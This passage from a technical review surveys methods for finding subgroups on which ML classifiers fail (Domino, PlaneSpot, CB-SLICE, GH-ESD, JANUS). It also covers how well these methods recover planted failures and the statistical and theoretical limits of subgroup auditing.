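PlaneSpot, from Plumb and colleagues, handles the same imbalance by shrinking the embedding. For each class, it compresses the classifier's own embeddings to two dimensions and adds a third coordinate, the classifier's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a chosen weight. With only two other coordinates, the embedding is much less likely to outweigh the confidence. PlaneSpot then fits a Gaussian mixture, the same kind of model Domino uses for its embeddings, and chooses the number of clusters with a criterion that penalises extra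 ones.

PlaneSpot ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors. A cluster with 20 errors among 50 images scores 8, so it ranks above one with 30 errors among 300 images, which scores 3. PlaneSpot needs access to the classifier's internals, works on one class at a time, and may merge two subgroups that appear in the same place on its map of the images.

### Putting a name to a group

To help people work out what the images in a cluster share, Domino suggests a phrase that describes them. It can compare phrases with images because its embedding model places both in the same space. It chooses from a large set of candidate phrases. For everyday photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues made these by combining "a photo of" with each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. For chest X-rays, they used text from doctors' reports.

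Domino first averages the embeddings in the group. The phrase nearest to that average would often just be the name of the group's most common class, so Domino subtracts that class's average embedding. It then takes the dot product of the result with each phrase's embedding and returns the phrase with the highest score.

For example, suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for cows and one for beaches, so "cow" has the embedding (1, 0) and "beach" has (0, 1). A group of missed cows averages (0.9, 0.6), and all cows average (0.9, 0.1). With the group's average, "cow" scores 0.9 and "beach" scores 0.6. Subtracting the average of all cows leaves (0, 0.5), so "cow" now scores 0 and "beach" scores 0.5.

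Domino needs labels and the classifier's predictions but not its internals, so an auditor can use it on a model that can only be queried online. It also needs an embedding model trained on captioned examples from the same field as the data. For recordings of brain activity, Eyuboglu and colleagues had to train their own on 6,254 recordings paired with neurologists' reports. Domino can't separate a subgroup from other examples if the embedding model doesn't distinguish them, and it can't name a subgroup unless one of its candidate phrases describes it.

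The subgroup's name also comes from a model other than the classifier that made the errors. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) reports a group of misclassified women whom Domino described with the word "man". Its method works on concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts, such as "dark skin", and then predict the class from those concepts alone. The method changes each predicted concept to see which ones affect the wrong answers, clusters the errors by those concepts, and names each cluster after the concepts its errors share.

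One test used pictures of land birds and water birds in which the background usually matched the bird. About 80% of the land birds shown over water were classified correctly, so the background alone didn't explain the errors. In one cluster, the model had also wrongly predicted the concept "medium size", and 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. A method that reported only "land birds on water" would have missed the mistake about size.

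On this dataset, 83% of the top ten images in CB-SLICE's best-matching clusters belonged to the known failing subgroups, compared with 62% for Domino on the same model. However, CB-SLICE had a list of concepts that already included the background. It needs training data labeled with these concepts, can't describe anything outside the list, and explains errors only in models with this structure.

### Conditions stated in words

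Some failures depend on how objects relate to each other. For example, a program that detects bicycles may miss them when a person stands in front. A full sentence, such as "a person is standing in front of a bicycle", can describe this subgroup more precisely than the tags "bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden", which also fit a person standing behind a bicycle.

Several methods already used language models for parts of the search. *HiBug2* (2025) searches combinations of generated tags, much as Slice Finder searches columns. LADDER, which *CASPER* (2026) summarises, retrieves sentences that point to attributes behind the errors and estimates from similarity scores which images have them. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) lets a person write any criterion and has a language model mark the examples that meet it, but the person still has to come up with the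 criterion.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, automated that step as well and added a statistical test. Their method is for object detectors, which mark each object in an image with a box, so it examines individual regions rather than whole images. It has three stages:

1. **Propose.** A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads a short description of the task and lists conditions likely to cause trouble, such as "bicycle at night". Separately, a vision-language model describes regions from a sample of the images, and the language model turns recurring details into further conditions.
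2. **Match.** A smaller vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, looks at each region and answers whether the condition holds. The matching score is its probability of answering "yes" rather than "no".
3. **Test.** The program keeps the regions that score above 0.5 and sorts them. It takes overlapping runs of at least five regions and, in each run, fits a straight line to the detector's error against the matching score. It accepts the condition if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2.

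The test assumes that if a condition makes the detector fail, the detector should fail more often on clearer cases of it. "Dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" passed. "Very distant cars" did not, because the errors showed no consistent trend. There were too few examples of "cars occluded severely by trees" to decide whether that condition passed.

The assumption can fail because the matching score measures the vision-language model's confidence, which may have little to do with how dark a street is. If a detector missed 60% of bicycles at night regardless of how dark it was, its errors wouldn't rise with the score, and the test could reject a real failing subgroup. Choosing the steepest of many short lines also makes it easier for a subgroup to pass by chance. This seems to have mattered little in practice, since a stricter rank-correlation test had an F1 score, which combines precision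 and recall, of 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the slopes.

### The GESD benchmark

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues built a dataset with known subgroups of this relational kind. They ran four object detectors and one segmentation model, which outlines objects exactly, on about 12,000 images of everyday scenes, roads and faces. Three experienced researchers studied the pooled errors and defined 42 failure conditions, 21 for detection and 21 for segmentation. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours marking which errors met each condition.

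The main measure is precision at 10, the share of the ten highest-ranked regions in a discovered group that belong to the true group. The table shows the detection results, for which HiBug2 used the same Gemini model as GH-ESD.

| Regions checked per group | HiBug2 | GH-ESD |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Top 10 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Top 20 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

GH-ESD and HiBug2 are nearly equal on the clearest cases, but GH-ESD does better further down the list. It also produced far fewer groups for a person to read, 102 compared with HiBug2's 3,666. Gemini 2.5 Pro, again used as the judge, rated 74% of GH-ESD's groups relevant to a true failure condition, compared with 36% of HiBug2's. Gemini had also written GH-ESD's conditions, so it might favour its own way of describing things.

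The benchmark is also easier than a real audit. After the annotation, the researchers replaced every prediction outside the 42 subgroups with the correct answer. This removed all errors that belong to no subgroup. Such errors are common in practice and can look like a pattern.

A repair experiment gives better evidence that at least one discovered subgroup was useful. The researchers used GH-ESD to find training images that matched the condition "bicycle partially occluded by a person". Further training on all the bicycle images raised a detector's average precision on bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6, while training that gave extra weight to the matching images raised it to 33.6.

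GH-ESD needs correct bounding boxes and labels, the detector's predictions, and two capable outside models, but not access to the detector's internals. It can't find a condition that was never proposed or that the matching model can't recognise. Most of its successful proposals came from general knowledge. Precision at 10 was 0.62 with only the conditions that Gemini listed from the task description, and 0.21 with only those drawn from the images. GH-ESD may therefore be least reliable at finding failures specific to one dataset, which an auditor is also least likely to guess.

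### Later versions of propose-and-test

Work from 2026 extends this approach beyond images and puts more emphasis on confirming the subgroups it finds. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) treats Slice Finder, Domino, Spotlight, HiBug2 and similar methods only as ways to propose candidate subgroups. An auditor can use any of them, but must confirm each subgroup on data separate from the errors that suggested it.

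*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares two language models by proposing differences between them from one set of responses and testing each difference on another set. Another language model scores how well a response fits one model or the other under the proposed difference, without being told which model wrote it. A statistical correction then limits the expected share of false findings to 5%.

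EvalRx, by Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), applies a similar procedure to models that handle text, images and audio. An AI agent examines a model's errors and proposes up to three explanations. For each, it must specify a rule that selects the affected cases, the effect's expected direction and minimum size, and the statistical test. The program fixes all of this before running the test, then returns a verdict of "supported", "refuted" or "inconclusive".

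Fixing the test in advance prevents the agent from changing the rule after seeing the result. But by default, EvalRx runs the test on the same cases that suggested the explanation, though it can use a separate set at this stage. A pattern that arose by chance in those cases can therefore pass the test.

The program tests repairs, such as a reworded prompt or further training, more strictly, comparing each repaired model with the unchanged one on held-out cases. Performance improved in all 12 combinations of model family and input type that Liu and colleagues tested, by 5.8 percentage points on average. These gains are good evidence that the repairs work but weaker evidence that the explanations are correct, since a reworded prompt can help for reasons unrelated to the subgroup it was meant to fix.

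## How well those algorithms recover known subgroups

To measure how often a search succeeds, researchers need data containing a subgroup they already know about. Most plant one by altering the training data so that a classifier fails on, say, cows on beaches. They then withhold the labels that mark those pictures and check whether an algorithm returns them. The success rate depends heavily on what counts as finding the subgroup, because an algorithm may return only a few of its members, or a group that looks coherent but leads people to the wrong conclusion about the model.

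### Domino's 1,235 settings

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a classifier and at least one subgroup on which the classifier failed. The data came from photographs of celebrities' faces, the ImageNet collection of 1.2 million photographs, chest X-rays, and 12-second recordings of brain activity (EEG). These collections already have detailed labels, so the researchers could use one label to define the subgroup and hide it from the algorithm. They planted three types:

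- Rare subgroups (202 settings) made up only 1% to 10% of their class.
- Correlated subgroups (706 settings) came from a link between the label and some other attribute. The subgroup consists of the examples that break the link, such as collapsed lungs without chest tubes and healthy lungs with them.
- Mislabelled subgroups (327 settings) had wrong labels on 1% to 30% of their examples.

The researchers trained a network for each dataset and kept the setting only if the network performed at least 10 points worse on the planted subgroup. Domino identified the subgroup in 36% of these settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

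Domino also gave the exact name of the subgroup in 35% of settings. For photographs, its top ten phrases included the right name or a synonym for about half of the mislabelled subgroups and a slightly larger share of the others. Wrong names from such methods can be baffling, and *HiBug2* cites "a photo of setup by banana" as an example.

### What ten correct examples can hide

The main measure in these tests is precision-at-10, the share of a returned group's ten highest-ranked examples that belong to the planted subgroup. Each subgroup's score comes from the returned group that matches it best. On rare and mislabelled subgroups in photographs, Domino averaged 0.64, about twice the score of George, the next-best method.

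On correlated subgroups in photographs, a much simpler method outperformed Domino. The simpler method only groups examples by their label and the classifier's answer. For a cow classifier, missed cows would form one group and false alarms another. Eyuboglu and colleagues suggest that this grouping may be enough when the correlation is strong. A classifier that relies on a cue will make most of its errors where the cue is misleading.

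Weak correlations can also make the test easy. Suppose a cue and a label each appear in half of 1,000 images and have a correlation of 0.2, the low end of the range in the benchmark. They disagree in 400 images, which form the planted subgroup. If the classifier gets 60% of those wrong and 25% of the other 600, it makes 240 errors inside the subgroup and 150 outside. Ten errors picked at random would have a precision of 0.62 on average.

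An algorithm can also have a perfect precision-at-10 when the group it returns misses most of the subgroup and consists mostly of other examples. Suppose a test set contains 200 pictures of cows on beaches, and an algorithm returns a group of 60 pictures. The ten highest-ranked all show cows on beaches, so precision-at-10 is 1, but only 14 of the other 50 do. The group therefore contains 24 of the 200 pictures, or 12% of the subgroup, and 60% of the pictures in the group show something else.

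The ten examples can be misleading even though all of them are correct. Plumb and colleagues point to cases in the Domino paper where the planted subgroup was people wearing glasses but the pictures returned were of men wearing glasses, and where the subgroup was smiling people but the pictures were of smiling women. Someone looking at those pictures might wrongly conclude that the classifier was biased by gender.

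Taking the best match also raises the scores of methods that return many groups. If a subgroup makes up 20% of the data and a method returns ten groups ranked at random, there is a 28% chance that at least one scores 0.5 or more. An auditor who doesn't already know the true subgroups wouldn't know which of the ten to trust.

A group's top ten images can match a known subgroup much better than the whole group does. In a 2026 comparison, Konforti and colleagues ran Domino on an ordinary network trained on the pictures of land and water birds. In the best-matching groups, 53% of the top ten images belonged to the known failing subgroups, but only 5% of all the images in those groups did. For CB-SLICE, run on a concept-based model, the figures were 83% and 76%. Part of CB-SLICE's advantage probably comes from clustering only the model's errors, whereas Domino's groups can include images the model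 classified correctly.

Konforti and colleagues choose not to score how much of a subgroup a method recovers. They argue that a broad subgroup, such as men with blond hair, may contain several distinct failures, and that rewarding a method for keeping them together would hide the differences. This is a fair objection to requiring a method to return a subgroup as one complete group, but it doesn't justify ignoring missing members, because an auditor who sees only a small part of a subgroup may describe it too narrowly.

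### Failures that nobody planted

A classifier trained on real images may have weaknesses that the researchers didn't plant. If they plant a failure on a rare breed of cow and the algorithm instead finds cows photographed at night, that counts as a miss on the benchmark, even if the classifier also fails on those photos.

Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also tested algorithms on simulated models, which are random number generators that produce more wrong answers inside the planted subgroup than outside it. The errors outside are scattered at random, so there is probably no other coherent subgroup to find. Domino generally scored higher on simulated models than on trained ones. The trained models' unplanted failures may explain part of the difference, but these models also tended to have smaller accuracy gaps, which are harder to detect.

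Konforti and colleagues trained a model to add two handwritten digits and planted two failures, one on pairs of ones and the other on pairs of twos. CB-SLICE also returned a group they had not planted, in which the model misread a 3 on the right as a 2 and so answered 5 instead of 6. This is likely a real discovery, but they judged such extra groups only by inspection because they had no answers to score them against.

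In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and a set of bright vertical lines, and made both more common on images with enlarged hearts. They treated the lines as a recorded attribute and the tag as a hidden one. Comparing images with and without the lines missed the much larger performance gap that the tag caused. A version of Domino recovered that gap without labels for either mark, but one of the groups it returned matched none of the planted combinations. The test can't show whether that group reflects a real weakness or an accident of the clustering.

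On real photographs of skin lesions, the same method returned a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which the classifier was 5% accurate. The classifier must have misclassified nearly all of the benign lesions as malignant. The method groups images partly by the classifier's predictions, and the researchers gave those predictions five times as much weight here as on the X-rays. The misclassified lesions may therefore have little else in common.

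Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem in GESD by removing all errors outside their 42 subgroups, but this prevents an algorithm from finding anything the experts overlooked.

### SpotCheck: a test with every failure known

Plumb and colleagues used computer-drawn images to limit failures they had not planted. Their test, SpotCheck, trains classifiers to detect squares in pictures that may also contain circles, rectangles and text, with varying colours, sizes, textures and backgrounds. The researchers choose one to three combinations of these features as failing subgroups and mislabel every training image in them. The resulting networks were about 99% accurate outside the planted subgroups and almost always wrong inside them, so they could have had few other systematic failures.

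The scoring counts a returned group as belonging to a planted subgroup if at least 80% of the group's images come from that subgroup. A planted subgroup counts as found if the returned groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of its images. A method can therefore return "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" separately and still get full credit for finding "zebras". The discovery rate is the share of planted subgroups found. The false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that belong to no planted subgroup, and calculating it requires a complete list of failures.

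Across 100 combinations of dataset and network, PlaneSpot had a discovery rate of 88%, Spotlight 79%, Domino 64%, and Barlow, a method based on decision trees, 43%. False discovery rates were between 2% and 9%. Several factors made subgroups harder to find:

- All four methods did worse when a network had more failing subgroups. Earlier benchmarks had mostly planted one at a time, so their results may be too optimistic.
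- Every method except Spotlight did worse on subgroups defined by more features, which are also smaller.
- All the methods struggled when a subgroup depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture.

Performance also depended on settings the user must choose. In a tuning test, Spotlight's discovery rate was 88% when the minimum group size was 1% of the data, but 49% at 0.5% and 48% at 4%. The researchers could pick the best value because they knew the true subgroups.

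Many of PlaneSpot's failures came from merging several planted subgroups into one. On average, 57% of the images in the subgroups it failed to find were in these merged groups. The researchers looked at ten of the worst cases on PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map, and in eight of them they could easily see the subgroups as separate clusters. In those eight cases, the clustering algorithm had merged subgroups that the embedding kept apart.

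Subgroups were much harder to recover in real photographs. Plumb and colleagues used COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and planted failures on subgroups such as "zebras" and "elephants with people". They lowered both 80% thresholds to 50%, but PlaneSpot still found only 48% of the subgroups, Domino 38%, Spotlight 14% and Barlow 9%.

Giving every image in a subgroup the wrong label is an extreme way to cause a failure. The researchers tried milder methods on 50 SpotCheck datasets. Mislabeling 30% of the subgroup's images produced all the intended failures in only five datasets, and leaving the subgroup out of training did so in none. The researchers acknowledge that natural failures may differ from planted ones.

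### Why the rankings change

In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) reran three of these algorithms on the benchmark that the Domino team released. The table shows their results alongside those from SpotCheck and COCO. The tests use different measures, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Method | SpotCheck drawings, discovery rate | COCO photographs, discovery rate | Correlated, precision-at-10 | Rare, precision-at-10 | Mislabelled, precision-at-10 |
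|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |

PlaneSpot comes first in both tests that its designers ran and last on the Domino team's benchmark. The choice of embedding probably explains part of this. PlaneSpot uses the classifier's own embeddings, and in SpotCheck the classifier is right on almost everything outside a subgroup and wrong on almost everything inside it, so it must represent the two very differently. Domino's benchmark plants milder failures. On its trained models, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that the classifier's own embeddings scored nearly 15 points lower than those of outside models on photographs. The difference was much smaller for correlated subgroups, where the classifier has to represent the cue, as with the chest drains.

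Domino's CLIP embeddings may also suit photographs better than drawings of squares. Plumb and colleagues found that this partly explained why Domino beat Spotlight on COCO but not on SpotCheck.

Yu and colleagues also introduced their own algorithm, MCSD, which beat all three on this benchmark. Its precision-at-10 was 47.4% on correlated subgroups, 61.1% on rare ones and 60.6% on mislabelled ones. MCSD links each example to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space, then looks for a set of examples with high loss and many links between them.

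The average number of links per member is a proposed measure of coherence that needs no planted labels. It would give algorithms credit for finding failures that nobody planted, but it isn't yet a reliable substitute for precision. On correlated subgroups, Spotlight's groups had more links per member than Domino's (4.78 against 4.14) but lower precision. MCSD's groups had the most links, but this is little evidence of their quality because the algorithm maximises links.

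### From a group of pictures to a correct description

An auditor can't do much with a group of images until someone works out what they have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people do this correctly. They trained a network on COCO images without planting any failures, then collected 60 groups of images in which the network often missed an object, such as a giraffe or a train. Twenty groups came from Domino, 20 came from PlaneSpot, and 20 were random samples of the network's errors.

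The 15 participants were computer science students who knew some machine learning. Each participant reviewed 12 groups. For each group, they looked at the top 20 images, described where the network seemed to fail, and marked the images that fitted the description. Three participants reviewed each group, and together the 15 participants wrote 180 descriptions.

The researchers then searched for other photographs that fitted each description and checked the network's accuracy on them. They called a description correct if this accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the network's accuracy on that object overall. They found enough photographs to judge 136 descriptions. Of the descriptions judged, those of Domino's groups were correct 73% of the time, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot's groups and 35% for the random errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically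 significant.

Participants found the algorithms' groups easier to describe than the random errors, and their descriptions fitted more of the images, about 13 out of 20 compared with 9 for the random errors. But descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were no more likely to be correct than descriptions of the algorithms' groups overall (60% compared with 61%).

The reason is that these algorithms look for errors. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people. An algorithm can group the 10% it misses, and every picture in that group fits the description "zebras with people", even though the classifier recognises most such pictures. A group's coherence is therefore poor evidence that the model fails on everything that shares the attribute.

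People also interpret the same group differently. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' groups, including one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions were different. The study was small, and experts might agree more often about images from their own field. Still, two auditors who run the same algorithm on the same data could easily report different failures.

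Yang and colleagues treat slice discovery as a source of hypotheses that should be tested on all the examples that fit a slice's description, including those the model gets right.

### Confirming a subgroup on new data

*Measurement Under Selection* extends this kind of test to language models. Its procedure, JANUS, takes a list of properties of questions, such as being long, and splits the questions into two sets. In the first set, it compares the gap in error rate for each property with the gaps that appear when the property's labels are shuffled. A property that passes must then show a gap of at least 10 points in the same direction in the second set.

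In the main test, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 160 questions by finding a code in linked tables. It got 65% wrong when getting from a project to its code took three lookups and 7.5% wrong when it took one. JANUS confirmed this pattern, four related ones, and one about where the needed rows were in the tables. On samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks, SliceLine found groups with high error rates, but JANUS confirmed none of the properties on its list.

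The model may still have had failing subgroups there. The paper's simulations used samples of the same sizes and included one property that raised the error rate. JANUS confirmed that property 80% of the time only when the gap in error rates reached 36 or 37 points, or 46 to 47 points in the configuration with the fewest questions and the most properties to check. When the gap was 10 points, the margin in Domino's benchmark, JANUS confirmed the property in less than 4% of simulations.

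## What a search of the data cannot settle by itself

Better algorithms will presumably find more planted subgroups than the algorithms in the last section did, but there can still be too many candidate subgroups to check and too few examples to tell a subgroup on which the model truly fails from one that did badly by chance. Even with unlimited computing power and examples, the data may not show which of two cues a model should use.

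### Too many subgroups to check

Suppose each example has 20 yes-or-no attributes. A subgroup can require "yes" for an attribute, require "no", or ignore it, so there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible subgroups. A computer that checks a million per second would finish in an hour, but with 40 attributes it would need about 385,000 years.

SliceLine and similar programs skip many combinations, but how many they can skip depends on the data. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, showed that probably no shortcut always works. One of their audits searches subgroups defined by combinations of attributes such as race and gender. It looks for a subgroup whose false positive rate, the share of negative cases that the classifier wrongly calls positive, differs from the overall rate. The audit multiplies this difference by the subgroup's share of the data,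 so tiny subgroups count for little.

They proved that this task is as hard as weak agnostic learning, a known problem in which an algorithm receives examples with yes-or-no labels and a class of simple rules. If some rule in the class predicts the labels clearly better than a coin toss, the algorithm must find a rule that also beats a coin toss, perhaps by less. "Agnostic" means that the labels don't have to follow any of the rules exactly.

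Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 500 of 1,000 healthy patients as ill, including 160 of the 200 smokers. The rule "smokers get flagged and others don't" correctly predicts the classifier's decision for 160 smokers and 460 non-smokers, or 62% of patients. So an auditor who finds the smokers has found a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions better than a coin toss. Conversely, any rule that does this identifies a group that the classifier treats differently.

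Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can efficiently solve weak agnostic learning, and therefore auditing, on every dataset, even when the rules are just conditions joined by "and".

The best reply is that this result concerns the worst case, and common methods handle many theoretically hard learning problems well in practice. Kearns and colleagues make this point themselves, and their proof supports it, because a method that solves the learning problem on a particular dataset can also audit that dataset.

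Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, used linear regression to search four datasets of 396 to 2,053 records for subgroups with unequal false positive rates. They often found them, even in classifiers trained to equalize those rates for each attribute separately. This can happen when errors in different subgroups cancel out. For example, a classifier that accepts only black men and white women can have equal acceptance rates for both races and both sexes.

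Such a search isn't guaranteed to find a failing subgroup, so one may exist even when the search finds nothing. The lack of a guarantee doesn't matter when the search does find a subgroup, because anyone can count the errors in it. The experiments measured results only on the data the algorithm had searched, so they don't show how well the results would hold for new people. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) offers an efficient method with a guarantee for one variant of the problem, but also shows strong limits on extending it to richer families of subgroups.

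### Too few examples to be sure

Suppose a model gets 10% of cases wrong overall, and an auditor wants to know whether a certain subgroup has an error rate of 20%. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives a formula for the number of members the auditor needs:

n = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is 0.1 and p₁ is 0.2. z₁ depends on the accepted risk of a false alarm, and is 1.96 for a 5% risk in a test for differences in either direction. z₂ depends on the desired chance of detecting a real difference, and is 0.84 for an 80% chance. The bracket comes to (0.588 + 0.337) / 0.1, or about 9.25, and its square is 85.5, so the auditor needs 86 members.

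Testing 1,000 subgroups this way would produce about 50 false alarms even if the model had no failing subgroups. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. With 1,000 tests, z₁ rises to 4.06. The table shows how this changes the sample size needed from the subgroup, and the total data needed if the subgroup makes up 1% of the data.

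| Subgroups tested | Members needed | Total examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 8,600 |
| 10 | 139 | 13,900 |
| 1,000 | 242 | 24,200 |
| 3.5 billion | about 560 | about 56,000 |

These figures assume that the overall error rate is known exactly, the labels are correct, the examples are independent, and the auditor chose the subgroups before seeing any errors. A random sample of the stated size contains the required number of subgroup members only on average. The formula also uses a bell-curve approximation, which underestimates the number needed when the test is very strict. An exact calculation gives about 290 members for 1,000 subgroups and about 670 for 3.5 billion.

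The number of subgroups therefore affects the sample size much less than it affects the computation, and much less than the size of each subgroup does. If 20 attributes each split the data in half independently, a subgroup defined by all of them contains about one example in a million, so collecting 86 members would take 90 million examples. The size of the gap matters too, since detecting an error rate of 15% would take 316 members, compared with 86 for a rate of 20%.

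Auditors who can tolerate a few false alarms need less data. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses to flag subgroups, limits the expected share of flags that are false. It ranks the subgroups by *p*-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large. With 1,000 tests and a limit of 10%, it finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest *p*-value is at most *k* × 0.0001, then flags those *k* subgroups. If *k* is 20, the threshold is 0.002, which is 20 times the Bonferroni threshold for the same 10% limit.

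In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) applied the same 10% limit to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They used records of 6,781 people to check whether any of 58 groups based on race, gender and age had a false positive rate more than five percentage points above average. They set a stricter standard for certifying that a group has no serious problem, because they consider wrongly certifying a group more harmful than wrongly flagging one.

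These corrections don't help if the auditor counts only the subgroups that a search returned. Suppose a model's true error rate is 10% everywhere, and an algorithm divides the data into 1,000 groups of 100. By chance alone, the worst group will have an error rate of about 20%. If the auditor tests that group on the same examples as if it were the only candidate, the failure will seem to be confirmed. On new examples, the group's error rate would be about 10%. JANUS obtains fresh data by splitting its questions into two sets. Using fresh data also reduces the number of tests, so an auditor who takes ten candidates from the first set needs only 139 members of each in the second.

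The best way to fix a shortage of examples is to collect more of them deliberately. An auditor who has the description "cows on beaches" can look for 86 such photographs instead of collecting 8,600 random ones. Collecting examples this way is harder for patients with a rare disease, and it works only after something has suggested the description.

Access to the model's internals is not much of a substitute for more queries. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small networks to estimate how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two known groups. With moderately large networks, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's hidden layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The researchers suggest that this is because the gap is calculated from the classifier's outputs, which already contain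 the necessary information.

### Two worlds with identical data

Imagine 10,000 cards, each round or square, red or green, and labelled "yes" or "no". Round and red usually go with "yes", and square and green with "no".

In world A, people labelled the cards by shape and made mistakes on 25% of them. Two workshops then painted the cards to go with the labels, succeeding 80% of the time in the first workshop and 90% in the second. In world B, people labelled the cards by colour and made mistakes on 15%. The workshops then cut the cards into shapes to go with the labels, succeeding 80% and 70% of the time. If each workshop handled 5,000 cards, the expected numbers are:

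| Cue that matches the label | World A, workshops 1 and 2 | World B, workshops 1 and 2 | Total in either world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3,000 + 3,375 | 3,400 + 2,975 | 6,375 |
| Shape only | 750 + 375 | 600 + 525 | 1,125 |
| Colour only | 1,000 + 1,125 | 850 + 1,275 | 2,125 |
| Neither | 250 + 125 | 150 + 225 | 375 |

Without a record of the workshops, the two datasets are identical. An ordinary classifier will use colour, which matches 85% of the labels, and get the other 1,500 cards wrong. In world A, it relies on a spurious correlation, and its developers should make it use shape. In world B, colour is the right cue and the 1,500 errors come from labelling mistakes, so the same repair would make the model worse. A slice discovery method receives the same input in both worlds, so it can't determine which repair is right.

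*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) uses these proportions as a counterexample, then proves a separate, general theorem about data pooled from several sources with no record of which example came from which source. For any such dataset with a spurious cue, a different process could have produced the same data with at least part of that cue being genuine. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the theorem holds even if the auditor knows the exact frequency of every combination.

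A further test used coloured handwritten digits, with shape as the genuine cue in one version and colour in the other. In the test images, the spurious cue matched the label only 10% of the time. A method called EIIL, which infers groups from the behaviour of a first model and then looks for cues that work in all of them, scored 67.2% when shape was genuine and 17.8% when colour was. Ordinary training showed the opposite pattern, scoring 14.5% and 80.1%. A method given the source of each image did reasonably well on both versions, scoring 66.4% and 84.7%.

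Auditors can use knowledge that isn't in the examples and labels. They know, for instance, that a picture is labelled "cow" because of the animal and not the grass. Many algorithms also assume that a model learns the misleading cue first, which is often true, but this assumption comes from outside the data too. Lin and colleagues ask researchers to state such assumptions openly. Researchers still need them when they can experiment on the model, because repainting the cards would show that the classifier uses colour, but not whether it should.

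### Information that can settle the question

In the card example, a record of the workshops would be enough. In world A, shape matches the label on 75% of cards from both workshops, while the figure for colour changes from 80% to 90%. In world B, colour is the stable cue, at 85% in both. Lin and colleagues show that their method can use other records in the same way, such as the time or place of a photograph, if the records meet two conditions:

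- Once the genuine cue is known, the record gives no further information about the label.
- For every spurious cue, there is some way to divide the data by the record so that the cue's link with the label changes.

Groups that an algorithm derives freely from the examples and their labels don't qualify, because the algorithm could put every "yes" card in one group and every "no" card in another. Group membership would then reveal the label, which violates the first condition.

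Records can be useful even if they don't label the hidden subgroup itself. Lin and colleagues trained a model to recognise smiles in celebrity photographs in which smiling was correlated with gender. Ordinary training reached 47.6% accuracy in the worst test setting. Without gender labels, their method reached 63.5% using four other recorded attributes, such as eyeglasses and blond hair, and 67.3% using seven. A method that used the gender labels reached 75.0%. Choosing suitable records still takes some knowledge of how the data came about. In identifying land cover from satellite data, climate records worked less well than location, and the researchers think this is because climate is itself informative about land cover.

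Data from more places helps only if the spurious cue behaves differently across them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, analysed a simplified mathematical model and found that if a spurious cue behaves the same way in every source, even unlimited data may not identify the genuine one. In one version of the model, halving the difference between sources quadruples the number of examples needed. A few dissimilar hospitals can therefore be more informative than many similar ones. Computation can also be a limit. If an unproven assumption about computational hardness holds, then in some cases an exhaustive search would find the genuine cue from a manageable number of examples, but no efficient algorithm could.

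### Guarantees for subgroups chosen beforehand

Another approach is to choose a class of subgroups in advance and correct the model until its predictions are right on average in each one. The class can be very large, such as every combination of up to four attributes, and the subgroups can overlap. It can't include every possible subgroup, because that would require learning the right answer for every input.

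Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, call a model multiaccurate if it satisfies the following condition for every function *c* in the chosen class:

E[c(x) · (f(x) − y(x))] ≤ α

E is the average over all the data, f(x) is the predicted probability, and y(x) is the correct answer, 0 or 1. For a subgroup, c(x) is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. The class also contains the negative of each such function, so the condition limits both overestimates and underestimates. Because the average covers everyone, the condition allows larger average errors in smaller subgroups. With α at 0.01, predictions can be off by 0.1 on average for a subgroup that makes up 10% of the data, and by any amount for a subgroup that makes up 1%.

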